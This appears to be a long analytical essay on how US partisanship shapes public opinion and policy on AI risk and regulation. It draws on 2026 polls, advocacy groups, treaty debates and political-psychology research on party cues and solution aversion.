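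Several organisations, which Gage calls "AI populists", think the problem is who controls AI and now want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. One is Tomorrow Together, whose co-founder Rob Flaherty worked on Harris's 2024 campaign. Flaherty said after the midterms that voters had begun the campaign without knowing whom to trust on AI, and that Trump's opposition to regulation had given Democrats the lead (ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026)).

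At the same Democratic conference, the data analyst David Shor called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation. Advocates of the two-party approach often say the same thing, but a party strategist sees it as a reason to claim the issue first, because a policy that the other party's voters like may win some of them over.

These groups sometimes oppose Democrats. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety rules. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from technology workers and teachers' unions, opposed five candidates in the general election, including Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez of California.

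Democratic leaders were slow to respond. In September, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) found that no party had claimed the wider issue of Big Tech and AI, although Democrats had begun to campaign on data centres. Barack Obama was privately urging Democrats to prepare a framework for a public debate. The New Republic's *Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI* called for a sharper contrast, urging Democrats to attack Trump for using federal agencies to help data-centre developers and to turn anger about data centres into support for clean energy. That might be good politics for Democrats, but it would tie AI safety to the climate dispute and require Republicans who want safeguards to join an attack on their own president.

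Some people want an alliance with the left for reasons beyond winning votes. One reader of the "second cause" essay argued that advocates who disliked the left lacked its suspicion of profit, so they joined AI companies to make the technology safer and ended up helping the companies race one another. The reader also thought that the most likely route to extinction begins with a few people using AI to dominate everyone else, and that the left is quicker to notice this danger. Others replied that much of the left doesn't believe AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, and that Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis already want safeguards.

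An alliance with the left would also mean taking sides within it. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) describes organisers who want a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control and others who reject the technology altogether. In one workshop at this large progressive conference, about half the participants said they used AI regularly, and roughly as many thought it caused more problems than it solved.

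Advocates' best allies depend partly on the policy they want. People who trust AI companies to make their products safe may do best with industry-friendly centrists in both parties. People who want a worldwide pause will find more support among progressives, because conservatives who dislike AI often dislike international agreements too. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* notes that the newly elected officials who favour measures as strong as a pause tend to be progressives, such as Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan.

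### Treaties, deadlines and changes of government

Yudkowsky doesn't tell his readers to choose a party, and his reasoning makes it risky to depend on one. He contrasts AI with causes in which partial victories count. Blocking one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, and an opponent of abortion can see a ban in one state as real progress. He argues that closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because the remaining researchers would carry on and everyone would die slightly later. A ban in Ohio would not protect people there, because a superintelligence could kill them from a data centre in Iceland.

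Yudkowsky wants governments to gather the specialised chips that advanced AI needs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He would accept air strikes on a secret data centre as a last resort. His precedent is the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it despite their hostility because the leaders of both expected to suffer in a nuclear war.

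Advocates of allying with one party sometimes point to environmentalism and abortion, where supporters have made progress even when their party was out of power. Yudkowsky contrasts these same causes with AI. If the parties governed for equal periods and one always repealed the other's safeguards, the safeguards would apply half the time. That would be much better than nothing for clean air, but a single four-year gap could defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence. Such gaps matter less for modest AI laws, such as a duty to report accidents, which do some good while in force.

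Advocates would find it harder to manage without Republican support if they wanted a treaty. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. A president can make some international agreements alone, but the next president can leave them, as Trump left the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Trump also withdrew from a missile treaty that the Senate had approved, so Senate approval doesn't guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. An AI treaty would have to keep the support of whichever party won the next election, and China would have less reason to accept limits if it expected the United States to leave after four years.

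Timing also matters. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* recommends finding a good candidate and spreading awareness before the parties choose their nominees. This plan makes sense if the greatest danger comes after January 2029, when the next president takes office. People who expect it sooner have to deal with Trump. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so they can hold hearings and block bills. But Trump can veto the bills they pass, and they will have far too few seats to override him.

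Advocates had faced a similar choice before the midterms, when Leicht urged them to make a deal with the tech right that would combine a federal override of state laws with safety rules for the most advanced AI. Some advocates preferred to wait for their opponents to lose power, while some of those opponents thought they were too strong to need a compromise. The midterms weakened the tech right in Congress but left its allies in the White House. Waiting had therefore improved the advocates' bargaining position, but they still needed to bargain, and AI had become much more capable in the meantime.

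Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, tries to combine the approaches. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) presents the midterms as a mandate for her party but says that dealing with the risks cannot wait until 2028. She and the Republican Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risk. She wants to strengthen it to let independent evaluators work inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause models whose makers have not dealt with serious dangers. Her party can campaign against Republicans on AI while she works with one of them on the bill, but each attack makes it harder for other Republicans to join him.

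How Republicans respond will depend partly on whether they see safeguards as an attack on their values or as a popular policy they could adopt. If they see an attack, they may oppose safeguards simply because Democrats want them. But if they see a popular policy, the parties may compete to look tougher on the industry, in which case Democratic pressure would have helped. ABC News reports that DeSantis, whom many expect to run for president again, has distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry. If he won the Republican nomination in 2028, both parties' candidates could promise to regulate AI.

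## What voters of each party say about AI risk

Republican politicians take less political risk in supporting AI safeguards if their own voters want them. By October 2026 a narrow majority of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with four in five Democrats. Democrats had also become more likely than Republicans to think that AI might wipe out humanity, whereas in 2023 Republicans had been more likely to think so. Still, each party had many voters on both sides of each question.

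### How Democrats became the more worried party

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats when chatbots first became famous. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. A YouGov poll that August found hardly any difference. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned that survey. The question was also only whether AI "could" be a threat, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could agree.

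Pew Research Center's yearly question about concern and excitement over AI gives stronger evidence of a reversal. In 2023, concern was 13 points higher among Republicans than Democrats. By June 2026, it was seven points higher among Democrats, after falling ten points among Republicans and rising ten among Democrats. A University of Massachusetts poll had already found slightly more worry among Democrats (60%) than Republicans (53%) in April 2025.

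Most of the change in Pew's figures came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. In 2023, 45% of liberal Democrats were mainly concerned about AI, about the same as Democrats overall. By 2026 the figure was 63%, seven points above the party as a whole. Concern fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while the views of moderates in both parties hardly changed. Views on AI had begun to differ by ideology as well as by party.

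Expectations about jobs changed in the same direction. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later, the share had risen to 75% among Democrats and barely changed among Republicans, at 68%.

Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, dates the parties' switch more precisely than a yearly survey can. Since April 2024, Jones, a sociologist, has asked 11 new people every day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", scoring answers from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). By the end of May 2026 he had 8,551 answers. The average Republican score overtook the Democratic one in December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidential election, and stayed higher.

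Jones can only guess at the reason. Republicans may have liked the technology more as it became more commercial, or Democrats may have liked it less as they came to associate it with Elon Musk. He also suggests that people support a powerful new technology more readily when their own party is in power. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in every Pew survey during Biden's presidency, which fits this last explanation, but two presidencies are too few to test it.

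Jones recruits volunteers from an online platform, and only about 5% of them were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. The study also surveys only eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, so each party's monthly average is imprecise. Average support for AI rose until about April 2025 and then fell by almost a point a year, so Republicans' lead did not mean that the public was becoming keener on it. In the last 30 days of the study, average support was 0.46, between neutral and "somewhat agree".

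The reasons people gave also changed. Jones invited respondents to explain their answers, and the odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year. Data centres are often criticised for how much of each they use, and these complaints connect AI to environmental issues that already divide the parties.

People can support developing AI and still think it dangerous, so Jones's study can't show what each party's voters believe about extinction. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports more direct evidence from a survey in early 2026, in which 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. The question didn't specify AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

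### The danger and the remedy in autumn 2026

Three polls taken shortly before the midterms allow a closer comparison. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. News coverage was heavy on those days, as former and current Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone and Trump called such fears a hoax. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, gives the results by how people voted in 2024.

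ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes the third poll, which the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, also conducted in October.

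| View | Poll | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| The risk is at least significant | Politico | 34% | 43% | 9 |
| The risk is at least moderate | Politico | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| There is a high risk of human extinction | ABC | 24% | 40% | 16 |
| AI development should pause | Politico | 44% | 58% | 14 |
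| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | about half | about three-quarters | over 20 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | ABC | 54% | 80% | 26 |

In the Politico figures, 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (17% thought it almost certain, 27% saw a moderate risk and 17% a significant one). Among Harris voters, 72% did (17% almost certain, 29% moderate and 26% significant). The two groups therefore differ by 11 points on the danger and by 14 on a pause.

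The three-point difference between the gaps is too small to conclude that voters disagree more about the remedy than about the danger. If the poll included about 700 voters for each candidate, chance alone could move either gap by about five points. The gap on the danger also depends on which answers are counted. It disappears when only people who think destruction is almost certain are included, and widens as milder answers are added.

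Much of the disagreement over a pause could come from different views of the danger. For every 100 Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk, there were 72 who wanted a pause. At that rate, about 52% of Harris voters would have wanted one, but 58% did. On this rough calculation, the difference in perceived danger accounts for eight of the 14 points between the two groups. The calculation assumes that only people who see a risk want a pause, which is probably not quite true, because someone might want one to protect jobs.

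The remaining six points may reflect rivalry with China, since people who fear both AI and a Chinese lead may reject a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that many Americans, Trump voters in particular, also prioritize staying ahead of other countries. At least 17% of Trump voters and at least 14% of Harris voters saw a moderate or greater risk but did not support a pause.

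Writers on both sides thought the parties had much in common. The Blaze stressed how closely left and right agreed, and *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, in the left-leaning Talking Points Memo, described "little difference between Republicans and Democrats". That is a fair reading of the Politico poll, but it is harder to defend after the ABC poll a month later. In that poll, the parties were 16 points apart on extinction, too large a gap to be due to chance, even if only half the sample answered that question. Independents, at 34%, were closer to Democrats.

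Agreement was broadest on a general goal, as one would expect of a valence issue. About eight in ten adults, including most supporters of each party, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Supporters of the two parties agreed less about priorities. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm.

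The widest partisan gap in the table was on regulation, and that gap was not new. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* puts the figure at 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans, close to ABC's results. Even so, most Republicans wanted more regulation than their party's president did.

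When voters say whether the government is doing enough about AI, their answers partly reflect their views of Trump. According to The Washington Times (2026), Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. Democrats wanted more rules, though they had less trust in the government that would make them. These answers might change under a Democratic president, even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

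Republicans were also divided among themselves. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. A Republican candidate who defends safeguards is therefore more likely to find support among non-MAGA Republicans, who make up about four in ten of the party.

Age may explain some of the difference between the parties. In the same poll, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Young voters lean Democratic, and the published party figures are not adjusted for age.

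### What the wording of polls can hide

The apparent gap between the parties depends partly on how strong a claim respondents are asked to accept. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, and its researchers called AI "relatively nonpartisan". But almost anyone can agree that a new technology is somewhat risky, and when nearly everyone chooses the same side of a question, the results can't show differences in how strongly people feel or what they fear.

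The partisan gap varies widely across polls that ask whether AI is advancing too fast. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites a May Economist/YouGov poll in which 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought so. About three weeks later, YouGov found 71% and 66%, a five-point gap. In October, AP-NORC found a gap of over 20 points, mostly because only about half of Republicans chose "too fast".

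The pollsters offered different answers, but this can't explain the low Republican figure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* shows that 16% of adults chose "not sure" when given that option, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose too fast, too slow or about right. In YouGov's June poll, however, 94% of Republicans chose either "too quickly" or "about the right pace", so reassigning the other 6% could have changed the result by at most six points.

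The remaining explanations are differences between the two samples or a real change in Republican opinion between June and October. Trump's attacks on AI fears in September make a change in opinion plausible, but nobody can confirm it until one pollster repeats its own question.

Support for "careful" AI development is also different from support for a "pause". In a December 2025 survey reported in Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Nine months later, only 48% of people in the Politico poll wanted a pause. Public opinion had not turned against caution, since voters can want companies to test their products carefully without wanting them to stop work. Democrats were more cautious than Republicans in both polls.

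Polls that ask how "concerned" people are about extinction are also hard to interpret. One commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, pointed out that some people will answer according to how likely they think extinction is, while others may report how terrible it would be. YouGov found in 2025 that more Americans had become concerned about AI ending the human race. The rise could have reflected either a higher estimate of the risk or more thought about the outcome.

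Labels like "moderate" and "high" don't correspond to specific probabilities. One person might call a 5% chance of extinction a moderate risk, while another, thinking of how many people would die, might call it a high one. If Democrats and Republicans use these words differently, that explains part of the gap between their answers.

Polls that ask which party handles AI better can make voters seem more loyal to a party than they are. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans in April 2026. But when ABC let people reject both parties in October, 49% did so, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans. The parties had been about level in ABC's April poll, so the Democrats had gained a small advantage, though neither party was yet widely trusted on the issue. AP-NORC found that only about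 half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to deal with AI.

Polls that advocates commission need extra caution. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, hired the firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. The margin of error of 2.2 points covers only the chance that the sample differs from the public, not the effect of a client's decisions about which risks to mention, in what order and against which alternatives.

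Organisations that favour faster development publish polling too. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, found that voters worried more about AI disrupting the economy than about it escaping human control. The result is believable, since other polls also find widespread fear for jobs. But respondents had to choose between the two worries, and many people have both.

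### Expected winners and losers

Democrats have long been more concerned than Republicans about the gap between rich and poor, and this disagreement extends to AI. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. This 30-point gap was almost twice the gap on extinction. But majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

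Republicans also expected more benefits. In the same poll, 41% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats saw a big chance that AI would lead to American dominance in the technology. But only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs.

In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians to learn whom people expect AI to help and harm, and why. They asked about prices, product quality and whether AI would assist workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to sort people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The method forms these groups from the answers alone, without using anyone's age, income or party.

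*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), which covers the version published in Public Opinion Quarterly, describes the four groups the method produced. Optimists expected AI to assist workers and lower prices, and favoured retraining and other help for people who have to change jobs. A large group saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers, and preferred policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on automation.

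These beliefs already divided voters along party lines. Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division, but their survey offers only limited support for this because it recorded opinions at one time and didn't test whether a campaign could change them. Believing that AI will destroy jobs is also different from believing that it will destroy humanity, and a politician who wins votes by appealing to the first belief may have no interest in the second.

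Politicians don't necessarily share their voters' expectations about AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found systematic differences in how the two groups thought AI would affect companies, consumers and workers. A council could therefore prepare for a different kind of disruption from the one its residents fear.

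Among American local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, Democrats supported regulating AI more strongly and consistently than Republicans. But by the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, a majority of the Republican officials had come to support it too. At that time, Republicans in the general public were more worried about AI than Democrats. This is evidence that the party more worried about AI isn't necessarily the one that more strongly supports regulating it, though the data on regulation come only from local officials.

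### How much AI matters to voters

A widespread fear may have little political effect if voters care more about other issues. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

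Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, but only about 2% both thought so and put AI in their top two priorities. The other 25% left it out. The 2% made up about a third of the voters who prioritised AI, so the other two-thirds must have had different reasons, such as jobs, children or data centres.

Expecting AI to cause human extinction seems to have made little difference to people's priorities. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two priorities (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but they are close enough to suggest that many voters who agree that AI may end humanity don't see that as a reason to vote differently.

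Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A parent who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first and still be frightened of AI. Some people may see little point in voting on extinction because they think neither party would do anything about it. A poll respondent who calls extinction "likely" may be expressing general dislike of AI without having thought about the probability.

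A July poll for the news site Puck (2026) found similar priorities. In it, 2% of voters called AI the most important issue facing the country and another 2% put it second, which placed AI below crime, at 8%, and the environment and climate change, at 6%. Yet in Pew's autumn survey, 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote. The numbers differ because Pew let people call any number of issues very important, while Puck and The Argument made them choose. Pew's 44% better measures how many voters might listen to a candidate talk about AI, while the 4% to 6% in the other two polls better measures how many were likely to decide their vote on it.

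Jain expects concern to rise once people see harm in their own lives. He points out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI. He also notes that ending the national right to abortion was unpopular in polls before 2022, but Republicans suffered the full political damage only after the Supreme Court ended that right.

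The comparison is encouraging for advocates who want voters to pay attention to AI, but less so for those who want to prevent extinction. Millions of people could feel the effects of the abortion ruling and then vote for candidates who promised to reverse them. Job losses might move voters in a similar way, but voters could not respond to an extinction after it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that voters would not treat AI as a priority without a crisis. The midterm exit polls are a later measure of whether they treated it as one.

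### Opinion in other countries

Most countries have little evidence about AI and party loyalty, but one large study compares left and right. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They first asked how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28. National averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, and the American average was 5.40.

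In an experiment, each person then saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either public safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. These three features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

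People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those that aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. This 12-point difference was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weak in India. People in China also leaned toward safety, but the difference was not statistically significant. About two in five participants failed a deliberately difficult attention test, but excluding them did not change the main results.

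Left-right ideology did not predict how strongly people supported regulation, and it had little effect on their choices in the experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favor government control more, but found only modest differences. Opinions depended much more on how risky and unpredictable people thought AI was.

This seems to conflict with the American polls, in which Democrats want more regulation than Republicans. Several things could explain the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. An American can be conservative on these questions and vote Democratic, or the reverse. They also combined seven countries where left and right mean different things, so an effect in the United States alone could disappear in the average. And people can agree that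 AI "requires regulation" without judging Trump, but they are judging him when they say that the government isn't doing enough.

Their results are therefore good evidence against the idea that the left everywhere naturally supports AI regulation more than the right does. They are weaker evidence about existential risk, because the survey didn't ask about human extinction. A person can want safety rules for police software without expecting AI to threaten humanity.

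Social position affected people's choices more than ideology did. Lundgren and Tallberg compared participants who had high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs with participants who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, though the group was more willing to put governments in charge. If politicians and their advisers resemble the first group, they may give safety less weight than voters of any party want.

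Countries also differed on who should make the rules. People in five of the seven countries studied (Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom) preferred international regulation to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and the Chinese preferred national rules. A treaty on advanced AI would need the United States and China more than any other country.

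## How party leaders and proposed remedies divide the public

Polls can show that Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on AI, but not why. Political scientists and psychologists have a fairly standard account of how a danger to everyone becomes a dispute between parties. Someone proposes a remedy that would cost an industry money or offend some people's values. Politicians who represent that industry or those people oppose it, and their rivals defend it. News outlets report the quarrel, so voters learn where each party stands. Many then adopt their own party's position, and some reject the remedy because the other party proposed it. Researchers have run experiments on most of these steps, but usually one at a time and on issues such as welfare, vaccines and climate change.

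### Disliking the remedy and doubting the danger

People can reject a warning because they dislike the proposed remedy, even before any politician takes sides. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, asked Americans whether they accepted a scientific forecast of global warming. Some had read about a remedy that relied on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about one that relied on the free market, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation agreed with the science, compared with 55% of those who read about the market remedy, according to the science blog The NESS (2014). The choice of remedy did not affect Democrats' beliefs.

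Democrats may have found neither remedy threatening. When Campbell and Kay studied attitudes to crime, liberals doubted the problem. Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports that supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said.

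Solution aversion isn't the only possible explanation for these results. A Republican may reason that people who want a carbon tax have a motive to exaggerate global warming, and so trust their forecast less. Such distrust can be sensible, and it differs from refusing to face an unwelcome fact. Either way, people judged the same evidence differently because of the policy attached to it.

Conservatives might react the same way to a warning about AI and extinction from someone who wants a new licensing agency, as might progressives if the person warning them wants to put AI under military control. An experiment could easily test this by giving people the same warning with different remedies and then asking how likely they think extinction is, but none has been published.

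Lawmakers have divided more over remedies for AI's risks than over the risks themselves. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans wanted formal government regulation. Only 2% of the legislators contacted replied, so these figures are rough, but differences in who replied are unlikely to explain why the party gap was six points on concern and 29 on regulation.

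Jacobson and colleagues also followed several state bills to see what made them partisan. In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews, and both parties supported the law. Two years later a Democratic amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. It carried no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

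Idaho's legislators had a similar argument over software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill first required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasised that nobody could see how the software reached its results. The legislature removed the bias requirement, kept a rule letting the public inspect the system, and passed the bill unanimously.

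Bills in both states met resistance when they connected AI to race, although the vote began to divide by party only in Illinois. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a strict party-line vote, but a stricter Colorado law on facial recognition won some Republican votes a year later. Its main witnesses were six academics, whereas civil rights and consumer groups had argued for the insurance law. Four laws are too few to show whether the witnesses made the difference, and none dealt with catastrophe. They do suggest that severe remedies don't always divide the parties more than mild ones.

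### Adopting the party's position

Once leaders take sides, their supporters can form an opinion by following them. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested how much people rely on this shortcut. He gave an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan to 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all of whom felt strongly about welfare.

Some students read about a plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. Others read about one that paid $250 and offered little else. Students were also told either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. They then rated it from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

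Liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if Republicans opposed it. Once students knew the parties' positions, liberals no longer favoured the generous plan more than conservatives did. Yet the students denied that party had mattered much. They rated the influence of the plan's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and that of the typical views of Democrats or Republicans at 3.25.

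Cohen found in a later experiment that party cues changed what people assumed about the policy itself. A Republican might see a job-training scheme as a way to teach skills if Republicans support it, and as a handout if they don't. Similarly, a voter whose party opposes AI safety tests may come to believe that the tests don't work.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on ordinary voters. The students were few and unusually partisan, and they had never heard of the plan. The report also quoted politicians arguing about it, so some students may have found the arguments persuasive. Cohen expected cues to matter less on subjects such as abortion, where people already know what is at stake. AI safety is closer to the invented welfare plan, because few voters know what an independent evaluation of an AI model involves.

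Voters also follow their parties outside the laboratory. In a long-running New Zealand survey, the same people gave their opinions on changing the national flag before and after party leaders took opposing positions on it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions* reports that 30.5% of National Party voters and 27.5% of Labour voters moved towards their leader's position. That is a lot of people for one campaign, but most voters didn't move, some because they already agreed with their leader.

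Surveys that interview the same people more than once can also show whether voters choose candidates who share their policy views or adopt the views of candidates they already support. If voters choose candidates based on policy, the opinions they hold before a campaign should predict which candidate they switch to. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, re-examined four cases where researchers had thought that campaigns or news coverage made voters give an issue more weight. He concluded that people had instead learned where the politicians stood and changed their own opinions to match.

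Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, found the same tendency in several countries. He wrote in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists* that voters usually pick a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy. Someone who voted for Trump because of food prices might then adopt his views on AI. Scholars still argue about how often this happens, and *Follow the (ISSUE) Leader?* (2019) notes criticism of Lenz's work.

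Field experiments give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers randomly assign the messages people receive. In *The Effect of Politicians’ Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, Kuipers describes one in which David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with state legislators to send letters to their constituents. Some letters argued for the legislator's position in detail, and others barely justified it. People often adopted the position in both cases, and those who had previously disagreed did not think worse of the legislator. This is encouraging for a Republican who wants to support AI safeguards, although the letters did not have to compete with industry advertising or a president's angry opposition.

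### The value of a Trump endorsement

In October 2025, the London firm Public First polled 2,051 American adults for Politico to estimate how strongly party loyalty affects support for legislation. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary bills. Each bill was described only by its measurable effects, such as a change in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and by which politicians supported or opposed it. The pollsters then calculated how large a tax rise would cancel out the appeal of an endorsement.

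Newsmax (2025) reports that the typical Trump voter would accept $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump supported, but only $27 for one that Republican lawmakers supported. Harris voters would accept $61 a month for a bill that Democrats supported, and would support a Trump-backed bill only if it cut their taxes by at least $33 a month. The Daily BS's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA endorsed policy* (2025) adds that Trump's support for a bill would matter more to his supporters than 1,000 new jobs in their state or a 40-cent cut in the price of eggs.

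The comparable figures for Trump and Harris voters, $65 and $61, are almost the same. Newsmax took the results as evidence that Trump's supporters are much more committed than Democrats, but it was comparing the $65 that Trump voters would pay to help Trump with the $33 that Harris voters would forgo to stop him. Nobody had to pay anything, and the bills had no content apart from their effects, so a voter could reasonably guess that a bill with Trump's support contained other things that Trump's supporters like.

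Trump's views on AI have changed, and some of his voters may change with him. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* drew on liberal and conservative statements he had made on the same subjects. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics tended to follow him whether his position was liberal or conservative. If he came to support strict AI rules, many of them probably would too.

### Reacting against the other side

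The $33 figure for Harris voters illustrates the last step, in which people reject a policy because of who supports it. Ma and Miles (2025) found the same reaction in two experiments on an imaginary trade agreement. They varied the parties' positions, and people supported the agreement less if the opposing party favoured it or their own party opposed it.

Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman studied this reaction in climate policy in 2018. They found in surveys that most Republicans accepted that climate change was happening, though less firmly than Democrats did. They then asked people about a market in emission permits, which Democrats had traditionally favoured, and a carbon tax designed to appeal to conservatives. Supporters of each party preferred whichever policy their own party had proposed. So an AI law designed around conservative principles may still not win Republican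 support if Democrats introduce it.

Van Boven and colleagues also found that people exaggerated how much the parties disagreed. This belief can be partly self-fulfilling, because people who think everyone in their party opposes a policy are less willing to support it themselves. People could easily make the same mistake about AI. A Republican who had heard only Trump's "hoax" remark might not guess that most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

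Who makes an argument can matter even when no party is involved. In 2010 Dan Kahan and colleagues studied about 1,500 Americans' opinions on vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. People who respected traditional authority and individual freedom from interference tended to see more risk in the vaccine than those who cared more about equality and collective welfare.

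Reading balanced arguments drove these groups further apart. Kahan and colleagues then attributed the arguments to invented experts, whose photographs and publications were chosen to suggest their values. The groups disagreed most when each expert took the position people would expect, and much less when the experts swapped sides. People seem to listen more carefully to an unwelcome argument if it comes from someone who shares their values.

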